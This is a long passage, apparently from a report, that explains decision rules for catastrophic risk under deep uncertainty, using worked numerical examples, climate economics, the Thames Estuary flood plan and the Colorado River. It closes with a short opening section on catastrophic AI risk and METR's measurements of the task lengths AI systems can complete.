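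She can also calculate the value of learning the true chance. With the weights above, knowing it before she chose would lower her average cost from $1.99 million to $1.07 million, so a study that settled the question would be worth at most $0.92 million for each year in which she used the answer. Without such a study, she still needs a rule for choosing, because the three estimates fall in three different bands.

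### Planning for the worst

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Heal and Millner point out in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics* (2013) that this rule needs less information than any other, since the planner only has to rank the outcomes. It is appealing because the planner can guarantee a minimum result without knowing any probabilities.

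The rule leads to an odd choice here if she applies it directly to outcomes. Neither safeguard removes the risk completely, so the disaster could happen whatever she does. The worst outcome costs 1,000 if she does nothing, and 1,002 or 1,025 if she buys a safeguard, so she should do nothing. Under this rule, she would never pay for a safeguard that might fail.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler avoided this problem in 1989 by applying the worst case to probabilities instead. The planner lists every probability distribution consistent with what she knows, calculates each action's expected cost under each distribution, and chooses the action whose highest expected cost is lowest. She used this rule when she bought the full safeguard.

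Her choice then depends on the most pessimistic estimate she allows on the list. If she dismisses the 10% estimate, the worst expected costs are 10, 7 and 26, and she buys the partial safeguard. To use the rule, she has to decide which estimates are credible, which is similar to deciding how probable they are.

Worst-case planning is also expensive as a general policy. Suppose she faces twenty such hazards and the 90%, 9% and 1% weights are right for each. Full safeguards for all twenty would cost an average of $504 million a year, including the remaining losses, while doing nothing would cost about $40 million. The worst-case rule is easier to defend when she can relax the protection later. Heal and Millner describe a study by Woodward and Bishop that applied the rule to a climate model with an ordinary scenario and a catastrophic one. The best policy under the rule was to prepare for the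 catastrophe and change course in 2085 if the ordinary scenario proved true.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between pessimism and optimism. The planner gives a weight of α to an action's worst result and 1 − α to its best, then chooses the action with the best weighted total. In the example, she does nothing if α is below 4%, buys the full safeguard if it is above 57%, and buys the partial one in between.

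Choosing α here amounts to choosing a probability, even though the rule is meant for people who have none. Expected cost rises linearly with p, so an α of 50% leads to the same choice as a yearly chance of about 5%. The rule also ignores everything between the extremes, so her choice would be the same if the middle estimate were 0.1% or 9% instead of 1%.

### Regret

Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimising the largest regret. As Heal and Millner explain, the planner tries to come as close as she can to the best available result in every state of the world, rather than concentrating on the worst outcome. She therefore counts wasted money as well as damage. The full safeguard does badly by this measure because, if the chance is only 0.01%, she will have wasted almost $25 million a year.

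The drawback is that an option she would never choose can change her decision. Suppose she could also ban the hazardous activity, which would cost $26 million a year and eliminate the risk. The ban's largest regret is 25.9. The partial safeguard's largest regret rises from 17 to 26, because at a 10% chance she now compares it with the ban. The full safeguard's largest regret stays at 24.91. She therefore switches from the partial safeguard to the full one, although neither safeguard has changed.

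### Averaging, and the case against it

The Bayesian answer is to put a probability on each estimate and average over them. The main argument for this is Savage's proof that anyone whose choices satisfy a few plausible axioms acts as if she had a single set of probabilities and maximised expected utility. One of these axioms is based on the sure-thing principle: if she would prefer one action on learning that an event will happen, and also on learning that it won't, she should prefer it before she knows.

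The philosopher John Broome, quoted in *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), accepts that the evidence on climate change does not determine every probability. He still advises using expected value, because its foundations are strong, and making the best estimates one can. In the example, the planner following this advice averages her beliefs about the hazard into a yearly chance of 0.199%. She does nothing, because this is below 0.4%.

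That answer depends on the weights. If she raises the weight on the 10% estimate from 1% to just over 3%, and lowers the weight on the lowest estimate to match, the average chance passes 0.4% and she buys the partial safeguard. It is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish a weight of 1% from one of 3%, but she now knows which judgment her decision depends on and can ask her critics about it.

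Daniel Ellsberg's experiments of 1961 are the best-known challenge to Savage's axioms. *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes a version with two urns. One holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and the other holds both colours in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they bet on. If they prefer it for red, they seem to think that less than half of the balls in the second urn are red. But then more than half must be blue, and they should prefer the second urn for blue, so no single probability fits both choices. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

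Many economists regard ambiguity aversion, the preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, as a mistake. If an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the proportions. Farber replies that ambiguity aversion may be sensible outside the laboratory. If two models of a situation disagree completely, the planner probably doesn't understand it, and something may happen that neither model includes, such as a green ball being drawn from the urn.

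Farber's point is a good reason to distrust the list of possibilities, but it doesn't clearly count against averaging. A planner who suspects her models leave out some dangers can give those dangers a probability and raise her estimate of the risk, as Ord and colleagues did for flawed safety arguments. Heal and Millner think reasonable people can disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is rational. Savage recommended his theory only for "small worlds", in which a person can consider all the consequences in advance.

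Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji developed a rule that includes both averaging and ambiguity aversion. The planner gives each estimate a weight w_i and calculates the action's expected cost under it, E_i. She then minimises

w_1 × φ(E_1) + w_2 × φ(E_2) + …

where φ is a function that makes high expected costs count more than proportionally. If φ leaves costs unchanged, this is ordinary averaging. If φ squares them, the scores with the 90%, 9% and 1% weights are about 109 for doing nothing, 35 for the partial safeguard and 636 for the full one, so she buys the partial one. If φ raises costs to the seventh power, she buys the full one. As φ becomes steeper still, the rule approaches Gilboa and Schmeidler's.

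This shows how ambiguity aversion can justify spending more than the average would. But the planner still needs the weights that people could not agree on, and also has to choose φ. Ambiguity aversion doesn't always favour more protection. Heal and Millner report that in their work with Simon Dietz, it could raise or lower the best level of greenhouse gas cuts, depending on how the models differ about the benefits of an extra cut. In the climate model they tested, it made cutting emissions more valuable.

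### How wrong an estimate can be

In info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, the planner starts with a best estimate and a limit on acceptable cost. The planner then works out how wrong the estimate could be before each action's cost exceeds the limit, and chooses the action that tolerates the largest error.

| Limit on expected cost | Highest chance tolerated if she does nothing | With the partial safeguard | With the full safeguard |
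|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million a year | 3% | 5.6% | 5% |
| $40 million a year | 4% | 7.6% | 15% |

With a limit of $30 million, she buys the partial safeguard, and with a limit of $40 million, she buys the full one. The method is useful for showing this trade-off between ambition and safety.

Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research, objects that info-gap's search for errors starts from the estimate and works outwards. Under severe uncertainty, the estimate may be far from the truth, and an action that does well near a bad estimate may do badly elsewhere. He also showed that info-gap is mathematically a version of Wald's worst-case rule. Ben-Haim replies that info-gap has a different purpose, since the worst case over an unlimited range of possibilities could itself be unlimited.

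Sniedovich's first objection matters little in this example. The highest tolerable chance is the same whether the best estimate is 0.1% or 1%, so the estimate doesn't affect the choice. His objection is serious when several quantities are uncertain, because the best estimates can then determine which action looks safest.

### When the expected loss has no limit

Averaging can also fail if nobody knows how bad a disaster could get. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called a "dismal theorem" about such cases. The argument has four steps.

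1. People value extra consumption more when they have less. Let C be future consumption as a share of today's. A common assumption is that the value of one more unit is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to a society that has lost 90% of its consumption, and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99%.
2. Let y be the natural logarithm of C, and suppose it follows a bell curve whose spread is known. Very large falls in consumption are then so improbable that the average value of an extra unit is finite.
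3. In practice, people have to estimate the spread from limited data, so they must average over bell curves of different widths. The result is Student's t distribution, which has a much heavier tail. With ten observations and a standard prior, the chance of a fall ten times the estimated spread is about one in 1.3 million. If the spread were known, it would be about one in 10^23.
4. Far out in this tail, each further drop of one unit in y multiplies the value of an extra dollar by e², or about 7.4, but hardly reduces the probability density. The product grows without limit, so the average is infinite.

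More data make the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite for any finite number of observations. Taken literally, this result implies that people should give up almost everything they have today to guarantee a little more consumption in the future.

Weitzman does not take the infinite average literally. He makes it finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from the value society puts on its own survival. If η is 2 and survival is worth 100 times yearly consumption, roughly the usual figure for an individual life, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. At 1,000 times yearly consumption, it is about 0.1%. The average can then depend heavily on the value assigned to survival, which nobody knows how to choose.

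The planner's decision can depend on the size of the largest loss in the same way. If the disaster in her table would cost $100 billion instead of $1 billion, she should buy at least the partial safeguard even at a chance of 0.01%. If it would cost $1 trillion, she should buy the full one at every chance on the list. If the loss were infinite, she could not compare the actions, because halving the chance of an infinite loss still leaves an infinite expected loss.

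In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) answered that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objected that the assumed value of consumption leads to absurd choices. Under that assumption, society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 10^(−1,000,000). In reality, people accept a tiny chance of ruin when removing it would cost too much.

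Nordhaus also argues that physical limits can remove the infinity. He estimates from an Antarctic ice core covering 400,000 years that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated this reply, arguing that even if warming has a ceiling, the damage from it may be limited only by the value of civilisation, which replaces infinity with a very large and uncertain number.

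Economic history gives some evidence on how heavy the tail is. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction C of its old level is proportional to C^a. The average value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite as long as η is less than a. Nordhaus estimated a from ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. For falls of more than about 15%, his estimate was 4.22, well above the usual η of 2. For falls of more than 70%, it was only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75, so the true value may not exceed 2. These were also national disasters, in which the rest of the world could send help or keep trading.

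Weitzman (2009) replies in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* that the basic ideas matter more than the mathematical form. He points out that conventional climate models also depend on assumptions about extremes, because economists extend damage estimates for mild warming to temperatures that nobody has observed. Nordhaus also criticises a function for valuing consumption that his own models use.

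Nordhaus seems right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, and Weitzman seems right that removing it leaves the hard question open. Nordhaus offers planners a practical test. An official who decides how far from a fault line people may build can plan for the 100-year earthquake, then the 1,000-year one, then the 10,000-year one. If the distance stops growing, she can stop there. If it keeps growing, her decision depends on events she knows almost nothing about. Expected deaths from the epidemics that Marani and colleagues studied also keep growing as rarer events are included.

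She should also compare the tail with and without the action. Nordhaus notes that the theorem does not include policy. If no available measure could stop the worst asteroids, the losses they would cause should not affect her choice.

### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, people should guard against serious threats without waiting for proof. Farber describes several versions by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who is otherwise a leading critic of the principle. In the mildest, regulators only have to take unlikely catastrophes into account. In a stronger one, they should buy a margin of safety, as people buy insurance, and its size depends on the price. In the strongest, they should find the worst case and try to eliminate it.

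The mildest version is compatible with any of the rules above, and the second resembles averaging with some extra aversion to risk. Some regulators instead limit the chance of a specified disaster. If the planner must keep that chance at or below 1% a year under every estimate, only the full safeguard meets the limit.

The strongest version, which requires eliminating the worst case, is no help when precautions carry catastrophic risks of their own, because every option could then end in catastrophe. Strict limits on research into dangerous viruses, for example, might prevent a laboratory leak but delay the vaccine for a natural pandemic. Suppose the full safeguard in the table could itself cause a $1,000 million disaster. If the highest credible chance of this is above 1.7% a year, the full safeguard has a higher worst expected cost than the partial one. At 10%, its worst expected cost is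 also higher than that of doing nothing.

The risks of acting and of not acting sometimes cancel, as in Ord and colleagues' example of the dropped pencil, where neither side has a plausible mechanism. When one side has a known mechanism and the other has only speculation, the planner should give more weight to the first. She must therefore examine both sides, and the objection to a principle based only on the dangers of inaction is that it doesn't require her to.

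Farber suggests a version based on Hurwicz's rule, in which regulators guard against both losing the best outcome and suffering the worst. This makes little difference when the best possible outcome is that nothing goes wrong, but it can justify much less caution about a technology with large possible benefits, unless α is high.

### Settling for good enough

Some planners choose an action that gives acceptable results in as many plausible futures as possible, rather than looking for the best action. Mogensen and Thorstad call this robust satisficing. Researchers at the RAND Corporation recommend it alongside Robust Decision Making, their procedure for testing plans on many simulated futures.

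The choice of action depends heavily on the highest expected cost the planner will accept. If her limit is $40 million a year, the full safeguard stays within it at all three probabilities, while each of the other actions does so at only two. If her limit is $9 million, the partial safeguard stays within it at two probabilities, doing nothing at one, and the full safeguard at none.

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the rule implicitly relies on probabilities. To say that one plan works in more futures than another, a planner has to count the futures, and counting seems to treat them all as equally likely. In a precursor to the rule, published in 1966, Martin Starr explicitly gave equal weight to every possible set of probabilities and chose the action that was best under the largest share of them. In the example, the partial safeguard is best for about 78% of the ways of dividing 100% among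 the three chances.

A planner who accepts such weights could just use them to calculate an average. Savage argued that anyone who puts probabilities on probabilities already has an ordinary probability, since the two levels combine into one. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible way to avoid this conclusion. If the evidence is too vague to support any exact probability, then no member of the set is the true one, and how much of the set favours a plan is not the same as how likely the plan is to work.

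They doubt that this will persuade everyone, and it doesn't help with the usual form of the method, which counts futures instead of using probabilities. Exactly one future will happen, so a measure of how many futures favour a plan looks much like a probability. The count also depends on how the analyst divides the possibilities. If she replaces the 0.01% estimate with ten slightly different ones, most of the estimates on her list will be low.

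Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to voting to defend robust satisficing against the alternative of choosing the action that is best in the most cases. They treat each set of probabilities as a voter. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean technology, and 40% prefer the tax alone. If someone divides the subsidy plan into a generous version and a modest one, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins. Under approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable, so most supporters of one subsidy plan would also vote for the other. Robust satisficing similarly counts every case in which an action is good enough, so it is also less vulnerable to vote splitting. This matters because analysts can divide a policy into as many versions as they like.

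The advantage exists only if the standard of acceptability is fixed. RAND's researchers usually define an acceptable result as one with low regret, partly so that the choice won't look foolish afterwards. But regret depends on which other options are available, as the example of the ban showed. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold, especially for catastrophes. If the planet became uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every option would have had low regret despite the catastrophe.

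One weakness of a fixed threshold is that it treats a plan that barely misses the limit the same as one that misses it by a factor of ten. Mogensen and Thorstad also accept that other voting methods might be better than approval voting. They note that there is almost no evidence about how plans chosen this way turn out in the long run, because the method is too new. For now, the best use of the method may be to rule out plans that fail in many plausible futures, with another rule for choosing among the rest.

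### Farber's proposal for US regulators

US agencies have to make such choices whenever they write rules about possible catastrophes. Their guidance on comparing costs and benefits is Circular A-4, issued in 2003 by the White House budget office (OMB). Under the circular, an agency that cannot estimate probabilities should present several plausible scenarios, discuss which is most likely, and consider doing more research before making a rule. Farber objects that the circular doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results.

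He proposes that the OMB adapt the language that federal agencies already use for uncertainty in environmental impact statements. Courts have interpreted this language. He would add references to specific techniques, including Robust Decision Making and Hurwicz's rule. He doesn't think any one method is right for every case, so he would let agencies choose but require them to explain their choice.

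Farber especially likes Hurwicz's rule because an official needs to decide only three things: the best outcome plausible enough to consider, the worst such outcome, and how much weight to give each. Suppose one model gives an expected harm of $1 billion and another gives $10 billion. An official who puts 70% of the weight on the worse model would use a figure of $7.3 billion. Legislators and journalists can follow this arithmetic, and officials make the value judgment themselves instead of having it buried in a technical model.

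This is an advantage over a list of scenarios with no conclusion. But the official has to decide which outcomes are plausible, and leaving out the most extreme one can change the answer greatly. Requiring the break-even probability as well would help, because critics could then see what an agency must believe for its rule to be worth the cost, whatever α it chose.

The OMB replaced the 2003 circular in 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the OMB rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one, so Farber's criticisms applied again. The 2023 version had also replaced the old discount rates of 3% and 7% with a single rate of 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. A loss of $1 billion a century from now counts as about $138 million today at 2%, but only about $1.2 million at 7%, so the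 choice of discount rate can matter as much as a hundredfold disagreement about the probability.

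## Making a plan that can be revised in time

Disagreements about probabilities and discount rates matter less if the planner doesn't have to make every decision today. She can choose a first step, decide what to monitor, and prepare the next steps. To design such a plan, she can use Robust Decision Making to search for the conditions that would make it fail, and adaptive pathways to put protective measures in order and specify when to move from one to the next.

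### Finding out how a plan fails

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes Robust Decision Making, a five-step method that runs the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan and look for futures in which it does badly, instead of predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it. One example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan was to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%. The plan ignored climate change, so in 2007 RAND researchers helped the agency re-examine it.

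1. Frame the decision. The participants agree on their goals, the actions available, the uncertainties they can't control, and a model that connects these. The water agency wanted to limit its total cost, including the cost of any shortages. It counted the plan as failing if this cost was at least 20% above the original best estimate. Six quantities were uncertain, covering such things as the future climate, the price of imported water, and the agency's ability to meet its own recycling target.

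2. Run each candidate plan through many futures. A future is one combination of values for the uncertain quantities, and analysts often use thousands. The water study used 200, and the 2005 plan failed in nearly 120 of them. This doesn't mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing, because nobody had estimated how likely each future was. Nor does checking a model against history narrow the range much. In an early study of climate policy, analysts used 1,611 futures that all reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, yet differed by up to tenfold in emissions by the middle of this century.

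3. Find the conditions under which the plan fails, which is called scenario discovery. A typical algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly cuts away slices that contain few failures, until a short description fits most of what is left. Suppose a plan fails in 300 of 1,000 futures. If 250 futures have both low rainfall and high demand, and the plan fails in 200 of those, the description "low rainfall and high demand" is right 80% of the time and covers two-thirds of the failures. A narrower description might be right more often but would miss more failures. In the water study, high costs came from three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least a 3% drop in the amount of it that seeped into aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected.

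4. Compare the trade-offs between plans, such as effort now against the risk of failure later.

5. Repair the plan and test it again. RAND tried adding new measures to the 2005 plan. It also tried having the agency compare projected supply with projected demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a set limit.

| Plan | Futures with excessive costs, out of 200 |
|---|---|
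| 2005 plan as written | Nearly 120 |
| 2005 plan with five-yearly updates | About 30 |
| With updates, more recycling and more storage of surplus water (chosen) | 25 |
| All the proposed measures at once, without updates | Almost none |

The updates removed about 90 failures, and the extra recycling and storage removed only about five more. RAND lacked good cost figures and ranked the plans by how difficult they would be to carry out, so it is hard to say whether preventing those five failures was worth the effort. The benefit of the updates also depends on the agency acting whenever the gap gets too large, as it does in the model. A real agency might notice the gap late or fail to act on it.

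### Putting measures in order

In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out a method for planning such updates further ahead, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. For each measure, the planner works out the conditions in which it would stop being good enough. This limit is called its tipping point. Here is an invented example for a coastal town:

| Measure | Enough until the sea has risen by | Time left if it rises 5 mm a year | Time left if it rises 15 mm a year |
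|---|---|---|---|
| Existing wall | 20 cm | 40 years | 13 years |
| Raised wall | 60 cm | 120 years | 40 years |
| Tidal barrier | 150 cm | 300 years | 100 years |

People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on the second column. The planner uses it to map the possible sequences of measures and the points where the town could switch from one to another. The town could build the barrier as soon as the existing wall is no longer enough, or raise the wall first and build the barrier later. Raising the wall would postpone the barrier by 80 years if the sea rises slowly, but by only 27 if it rises fast.

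She then chooses signposts, which are the quantities she will monitor, and a trigger for each switch. In this example, the signpost is the sea level. The trigger for building the barrier has to be well below 60 cm, since the town needs time to build it.

### The Thames Estuary plan

The Environment Agency, which manages the risk of tidal flooding in England, published a plan of this kind for London and the Thames Estuary in 2012. Upstream of the Thames Barrier, walls and embankments hold back ordinary high tides, and the barrier closes when a higher tide would spill over them. Defences downstream have to withstand storm tides without the barrier's protection.

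The plan has to work for a wide range of sea levels. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the first ten years of monitoring, the sea at Southend rose by 1.4 mm a year from 1911 to 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year from 1990 to 2018. At the later rate, it would rise by about 40 cm from 1990 to 2100. The agency plans for 1.15 m, the highest scenario in the UK's 2018 climate projections, and tests the plan against other scenarios. To reach 1.15 m by 2100, the sea would have to rise by an average of almost 13 mm a year from 2018.

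The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the measures and their current deadlines:

| Deadline | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2040 | Raise some downstream defences by 30–60 cm |
| 2040 | Choose how to upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier |
| 2050 | Raise some upstream defences by about 50 cm |
| 2070 | Have the upgraded or new barrier working |
| 2070 | Raise downstream defences by another 100–150 cm |
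| 2090 | Raise some upstream defences by another 50 cm |
| 2120 | Have a barrier with locks and a second set of gates |

If the projections change, the agency will move the dates but keep the heights. It is considering seven options for the barrier, four of which have similar balances of costs and benefits. The three with locks and a second set of gates are too expensive to justify yet. However, the agency expects to need these features by 2120 whichever option it chooses, and it could add them to any of the other four later.

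The Environment Agency uses ten indicators to check whether the plan is still on course, including sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, the barrier's closures and reliability, and the number of people and properties at risk. It reviews the indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

The two main changes in the first update, in 2023, brought forward the first raising of the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050 and the choice of a barrier from 2050 to 2040, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

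The upstream date moved earlier partly because the agency adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise. The monitoring review gave a second reason, which was a higher estimate of the present level of spring tides (the highest regular tides). A better measurement of the starting level can therefore bring a deadline forward even if the sea is rising no faster than expected. For storm tides, the new starting level was lower than before, and the review suggested that this might allow the first downstream work to happen later. The agency kept the date for that work at 2040 but now allows 10 to 15 years to plan it instead of five.

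The agency moved the barrier decision, by contrast, because it wanted more time for planning and approval before construction. It still expected to need the new or upgraded barrier by 2070.

Past measurements alone would have been a poor guide. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) projected the sea-level record at Southend forward and found that a rise much faster than the plan assumed was unlikely. Five years later, the agency was using a higher projection. A trend line fitted to past sea levels can easily miss a later acceleration, so the plan also needs climate models.

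### The timing test

An adaptive plan works only if the warning comes early enough. Let W be the date when the signpost first shows the danger, H the date when the harm would begin, D the detection delay (the time it takes people to recognise the warning), and L the lead time of the protective measure. The plan passes if

H − W > D + L

The official Thames dates pass this test. A new barrier could take as long as 30 years to build, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026), which summarises a report in the *Financial Times*. Monitoring reviews take place every five years, so a warning might go unnoticed for that long, which makes D + L 35 years. A warning that appeared in 2026 would come 44 years before the agency expects the present barrier to become inadequate, leaving nine years to spare. The warning would have to appear before 2035 to leave enough time.

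According to the same report, senior agency officials have told ministers that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates close more often than anticipated. Those dates are only 24 to 34 years away, which is too soon if the detection delay and lead time together take 35 years. If ministers treat the officials' advice as the warning, only the lead time remains, but a barrier started today could still take until 2056. The government might have to start by 2030 to have one by 2060, and might have needed to start in 2020 to have one by 2050.

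The 2012 plan would have failed too, even if its sea level forecast had been correct, because choosing a barrier in 2050 and needing it in 2070 would have left only 20 years to build it.

When a plan fails the test, the planner can look for an earlier signpost, check it more often, shorten the lead time, or postpone the harm. The Thames plan tries some of these. Higher upstream walls would let more tides through safely, so the barrier would close less often and be easier to maintain. Buying land and designing a barrier before choosing the final option would also shorten the lead time. If none of these is enough, the planner has to build before the warning comes. Monitoring can't replace existing protection against hazards that strike without a usable warning.

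The detection delay can also be longer than the interval between reviews. The Environment Agency planned to publish its updated plan in 2022 but did so in April 2023. It expected to do its 15-year monitoring review in 2025 and added a summary to its website in August 2026, according to the update log of its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). A delay of about a year matters little with nine years to spare, but would matter a great deal on the officials' new dates.

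### Where to put the trigger

If the signpost rises at a steady rate, the latest safe trigger is

trigger = limit − rate × (D + L)

In the coastal town, the raised wall is enough until the sea has risen 60 cm. If detection takes five years and the barrier takes 15 to build, the trigger should be at 50 cm if the sea rises 5 mm a year, or 30 cm if it rises 15 mm a year.

The planner doesn't know how fast the sea will rise. If she sets the trigger at 50 cm and the sea rises fast, she will have less than seven years left when it reaches the trigger, and the town will lack adequate protection for about 13 years. If she sets it at 30 cm and the sea rises slowly, she will finish the barrier 40 years before the town needs it. A better trigger combines level and rate. For instance, she could start work when the sea is on course to reach 60 cm within 20 years. She would then have to estimate the rate,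 and on the Thames the estimate depends heavily on whether she starts from 1911 or 1990.

Some signposts also vary a lot from year to year. The agency wants the Thames Barrier to close no more than 50 times a year on average, because more frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance. The barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but only two other years up to mid-2020 had more than ten closures. The 2021 review found no statistically significant increase in closures. A trigger of 50 closures in a single year would therefore have given a false alarm in 2014.

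Averaging over ten years would have avoided that false alarm, but it delays real warnings. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the barrier has closed more than 221 times since 1982, or about five times a year, and that the *Financial Times* expects closures to reach 50 a year by 2035. If closures grew at a constant percentage rate from five a year in 2026 to 50 in 2035, and kept growing at that rate, the ten-year average would not reach 50 until 2038 or 2039, when the barrier would be closing about 120 times a year. Average sea level is a better early signpost because it varies less and starts to rise long before closures become frequent.

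The number of false alarms a planner should accept depends on which response the trigger starts. She weighs the cost of responding to a false alarm, C, against the net benefit of responding to a true one, B, as with the flood wall and the possible doubling of the flood rate. She should respond when the probability that the alarm is true, p, is above C/(B + C).

Suppose B is £1 billion. If a false alarm would waste £100 million on designing a barrier and reserving land, the planner should take those steps when p is above 9%. If a false alarm would waste £5 billion on construction, she should wait to build until p is above 83%. She can therefore set an early trigger for design work and a later one for construction. Completing the design also shortens the lead time, so the second trigger can come later and still pass the timing test.

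### How adaptive plans go wrong

People may ignore a trigger, especially when those who monitor the signpost are not the ones who have to act. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the fixed tidal defences on the Thames, or 39% by length. The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE) says more than 3,000 riverbank owners are responsible for defences, and participants at its roundtable discussed whether the work would need new legislation. Rosanes reports that some people inside the agency doubt that raising the upstream walls is feasible because so many landowners would be involved. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion, and nobody has yet decided how to pay for it. In such a case, a trigger may lead to a report but little action. The planner can make action more likely by agreeing in advance who will act and where the money will come from, and by requiring officials to explain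 publicly any decision not to act.

Officials can also move a deadline when it becomes inconvenient. The Thames Barrier's designers expected it to last until 2030, and the agency later extended this to 2070. A new engineering assessment can justify an extension, but officials can also be tempted by the prospect of saving billions of pounds. One safeguard is to have someone outside the organisation check any change that delays spending.

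An early choice can also rule out later ones. A new Thames barrier would need land on the riverbanks, and the agency has identified possible sites at Long Reach and Gravesend Reach. Until it chooses among its seven options, it wants rights to the land for all of them, because demand for land in the estuary is high and houses built on a site could rule it out. This costs money, but committing to the wrong site could cost more. Flood protection can also encourage people to build in places that then become harder to give up. Between 2009 and the 2021 review, the number of homes in the plan's area rose by 17% and their value by 61%, though rising house prices probably explain much of the increase in value.

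Finally, the model may leave out a possible future that would change the decision. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a law under which the government covers part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues instead varied these payments from 0% to 100% of uninsured losses, along with 16 other quantities, and ran thousands of combinations. The results depended most on the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay and the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses. The law saved taxpayers money over a wide range of both.

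In that case the missing futures were easy to add once someone questioned the assumption, but others are harder to spot. The Thames plan's 2070 date marks when rising storm tides would make the barrier inadequate, but the officials' new dates reflect wear from frequent use. The agency monitored closures and the condition of its defences, so it had some chance of noticing this wear. A planner should likewise monitor the protection as well as the hazard.

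### Evidence that the methods help

Most of the evidence comes from simulations or from people who developed the methods. In the water study, failures fell from 120 under the old plan to 25 under the new one, but this result comes from RAND's model and the same 200 futures that revealed the old plan's weaknesses. A fairer test would use futures the analysts had not seen when they repaired the plan, or preferably a different model. Even a fairer test wouldn't show that the agency would carry out the updates.

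Lempert and colleagues also report that the analysis helped the water agency win support for its plan, even from people who doubted climate change. They add that many other water agencies have since begun using the method, which suggests that planners find it useful. They say the terrorism insurance analysis contributed significantly to the debate, and Congress did renew the law. But Congress might have renewed it anyway, and RAND is not a neutral judge of its own influence.

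Under the Thames plan, the agency brought two major deadlines forward after ten years of monitoring, well before either original deadline. This is how an adaptive plan should work, but paying for the walls and a barrier in time will be harder.

The Colorado River shows that better analysis doesn't guarantee agreement on a plan. The US Bureau of Reclamation is choosing operating rules for the river's reservoirs after 2026. Its *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) compares the options by how well they perform across a broad range of river flows and by the flows in which each is likely to fail. Analysts ran each option through 400 sequences of flows, according to RiverWare (2026), whose software they used. Critics said the flow estimates still left out future scarcity caused by climate change, according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options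 don’t go far enough* (2026). In January 2026, the seven states that share the river had not agreed on a deal.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Executive Summary* of the final study warns that in critically dry futures, even unprecedented cuts in water use might not stabilise the reservoirs. The states therefore can't count on any of the options working in every future, but they still have to decide who will use less water.

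## Planning for catastrophic AI risks

The AI planner has no catastrophes to count, and forecasts of the risk differ more than a hundredfold. Researchers regularly test what AI systems can do, though, so she has measurements of some of the risk's causes. She is in a similar position to the planner with the new battery, who knew only how fast the number in use was growing. But twice as many batteries should cause twice as many fires, while nobody knows how much the risk of catastrophe grows when AI systems become twice as capable.

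### Measuring what AI systems can do

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that gives people and AI systems the same tasks, mostly in software, and times the people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as how long a task takes people when the system should succeed at it with a given reliability, such as 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these horizons double about every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

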